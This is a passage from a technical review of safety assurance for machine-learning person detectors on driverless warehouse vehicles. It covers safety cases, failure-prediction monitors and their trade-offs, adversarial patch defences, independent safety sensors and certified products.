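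Later work has concentrated on keeping such safety cases up to date. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) uses emergency braking on a driverless factory vehicle as its example. It expresses each piece of evidence as a measurement or logical formula, so that software can identify what a change has invalidated. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) extends safety cases to vision-language-action models and cites SMIRK. *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026) is a conceptual study of how such a product could gain approval. Two engineers at RISE, the Swedish institute that maintains SMIRK, supervised the study.

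*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review from November, presents SMIRK as an example of a monitor that keeps unreliable outputs from directly influencing a system. That is accurate, but when SMIRK's monitor rejects an output, the vehicle does not brake. This makes some sense with a driver at the wheel, but a driverless pallet carrier should stop when its monitor detects unfamiliar input.

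### How many misses recent monitors catch

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor trained specifically to predict when a YOLO detector will miss a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose image model and rejects the image if they diverge. The monitor was set to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. In the images it accepted, the detector found 84.5% of people, compared with 64.3% across all images.

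The test images were difficult, with four people each on average, so these rates don't predict performance in a warehouse. But even when the monitor approved, the detector missed about one person in six. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to only 71.4%. Three general methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs barely helped in ordinary conditions, where the share reached about 65%, because detectors also miss people in images that look familiar.

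A 5% false-alarm rate is also high for a moving machine. At ten images a second, it would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average. The vehicle could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but that would delay its response to real failures.

The monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues tested looks for patterns in a laser-based detector's internal activity over several scans. The detector missed at least one road user in the path ahead in 15% of the test scans. The table shows how often the monitor raised a false alarm on the other scans, depending on the share of failures it had to catch.

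| Failing scans caught | False alarms on the other scans |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | More than 90% |

Suppose the warehouse detector misses one person in 100,000. A monitor would have to catch 99% of those misses to reach one in ten million, the target for safety integrity level 2. A monitor like this one, set to catch that many, would keep the vehicle stopped almost all the time. If it caught half of them, the miss rate would fall only to one in 200,000.

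A warehouse aisle is simpler than a city street, so a monitor trained for one warehouse might do much better. Yatbaz and colleagues also present their monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not as safety assurance on its own. Developers should still report both the safety a monitor adds and the work it prevents, which *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes scoring separately. The paper's pedestrian-braking example assumes that the car stops instantly, so it doesn't account for the harm a late alarm could cause.

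Monitors are more promising for conditions that affect the whole image. An early version of SMIRK's autoencoder processed entire images and showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it couldn't distinguish a pedestrian from a cone. On the warehouse vehicle, a similar monitor could help enforce the limits of the operational design domain.

### Patch detectors and attackers who know about them

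Defences that find and remove adversarial patches are also a kind of monitor. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared nine such defences on 11 detectors. Without a defence, patches reduced the average precision of person detection to 31%, and the three best defences raised it to about 76%.

These defences are also vulnerable to distribution shift. One of them, SAC, had a precision of 4% on a type of patch absent from its training data. Retraining it on a wider range of patches, which still didn't include that type, raised its precision to 71%.

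An attacker who knows which defence is in use can design a patch to defeat both the detector and the defence. These adapted attacks bypassed SAC easily and substantially weakened several other defences. PAD resisted them relatively well, but it takes about 30 seconds per image, during which the vehicle would travel 60 metres. NutNet, the best performer against ordinary patches, needs only about 0.07 seconds but was more vulnerable to adapted attacks than PAD. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for their monitor, because an attacker might fool both of the models it compares.

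The vehicle could stop whenever it suspects a patch, without trying to remove it. PAD tends to mistake people for patches, but the vehicle would then correctly stop for the person instead of erasing them from the image. False alarms on posters and pallet labels could still make the vehicle impractical.

### When another sensor carries the safety function

At usage level C, the network is outside the safety function, and a sensor with no learned component can protect people instead. SMIRK shows that adding such a sensor isn't enough. Its radar detects the object first, but the car brakes only if the network also detects a person. If the network misses the person, the car doesn't brake, even though the radar detection was correct.

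In the level C version of the warehouse vehicle, the laser scanner stops the drive by itself. If the network slows the vehicle from 2 to 1 metre per second when it detects someone, the stopping distance with the same brakes falls from 1 metre to 0.25 metres. If the network misses the person, the scanner still stops the vehicle from full speed, provided its protective field is at least 1 metre long.

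The main claim in the safety case then changes from "the network misses at most one person in ten million" to "the scanner stops the vehicle for anyone in its field". The network's developer only has to show that the network can't delay or cancel the scanner's stop.

A manufacturer could easily undo this separation later. If customers complain about stops for harmless pallets, the manufacturer might let the network cancel the scanner's signal whenever it detects no person. A worker the network missed would then be in danger again, and the network would return to level A1 and need the evidence that level requires.

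*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tested a separate safety layer in a driving simulator. The researchers hid an obstacle from the learned layer, and without the safety layer the car collided in every run. With it, the car braked in time but never finished the route, partly because the test ended when the car stopped. Kurzidem and colleagues likewise observe that conventional safety measures often restrict autonomous machines too much, which is why manufacturers want AI.

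### Products with a safety rating

Some newer sensors may reduce the need for a learned detector above the scanner's beam. *SICK launches ‘first’ 3D ToF camera with PL c* (Allinson, 2023) describes the safeVisionary2, a camera that measures distance by timing reflected light. The camera has performance level (PL) c, on a scale from a to e in the machinery standard ISO 13849. PL c corresponds roughly to safety integrity level 1. The camera's safety range is 2 metres, which is enough for the example vehicle at 2 metres per second but not at 3 metres per second, when it needs 2.25 metres to stop.

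Sonair's ADAR One, an ultrasonic sensor certified in June 2026, has a higher rating, safety integrity level 2 and PL d. Sonair's Knut Sandven describes it as a layer that "sits beneath any camera, AI stack, or motion system" in New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*. This placement fits usage level C. The network above it could be one like that described in SICK's *VISIONARY A-ASSIST* (2025), which uses AI to distinguish people from objects and reduce false alarms.

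Invanta makes a camera sensor that uses AI to detect people and stops an industrial machine when it detects someone in a critical zone. According to the company's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), the sensor is certified to safety integrity level 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. This is evidence that certification is possible, but the announcement describes a rating for the sensor and doesn't establish how often its network misses people.

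That distinction matters because a rating can cover the electronics and conventional software but not errors in what the network has learned. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* describes the methods and tools for achieving safe AI as currently unclear. Marketing can add to the confusion. For example, LUIS Technology advertises a "safe AI camera" that communicates with the vehicle in a functionally safe environment. A safe connection ensures that the network's output arrives intact, not that the output is correct.

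A buyer can ask Invanta or any other manufacturer which failures the rating covers and what tests support it. At ten encounters an hour, level 1 allows about one dangerous failure per million encounters. Even if the network's misses could account for all of those failures, supporting that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3 million independent encounters without a miss, or 150 days of the example fleet's work.
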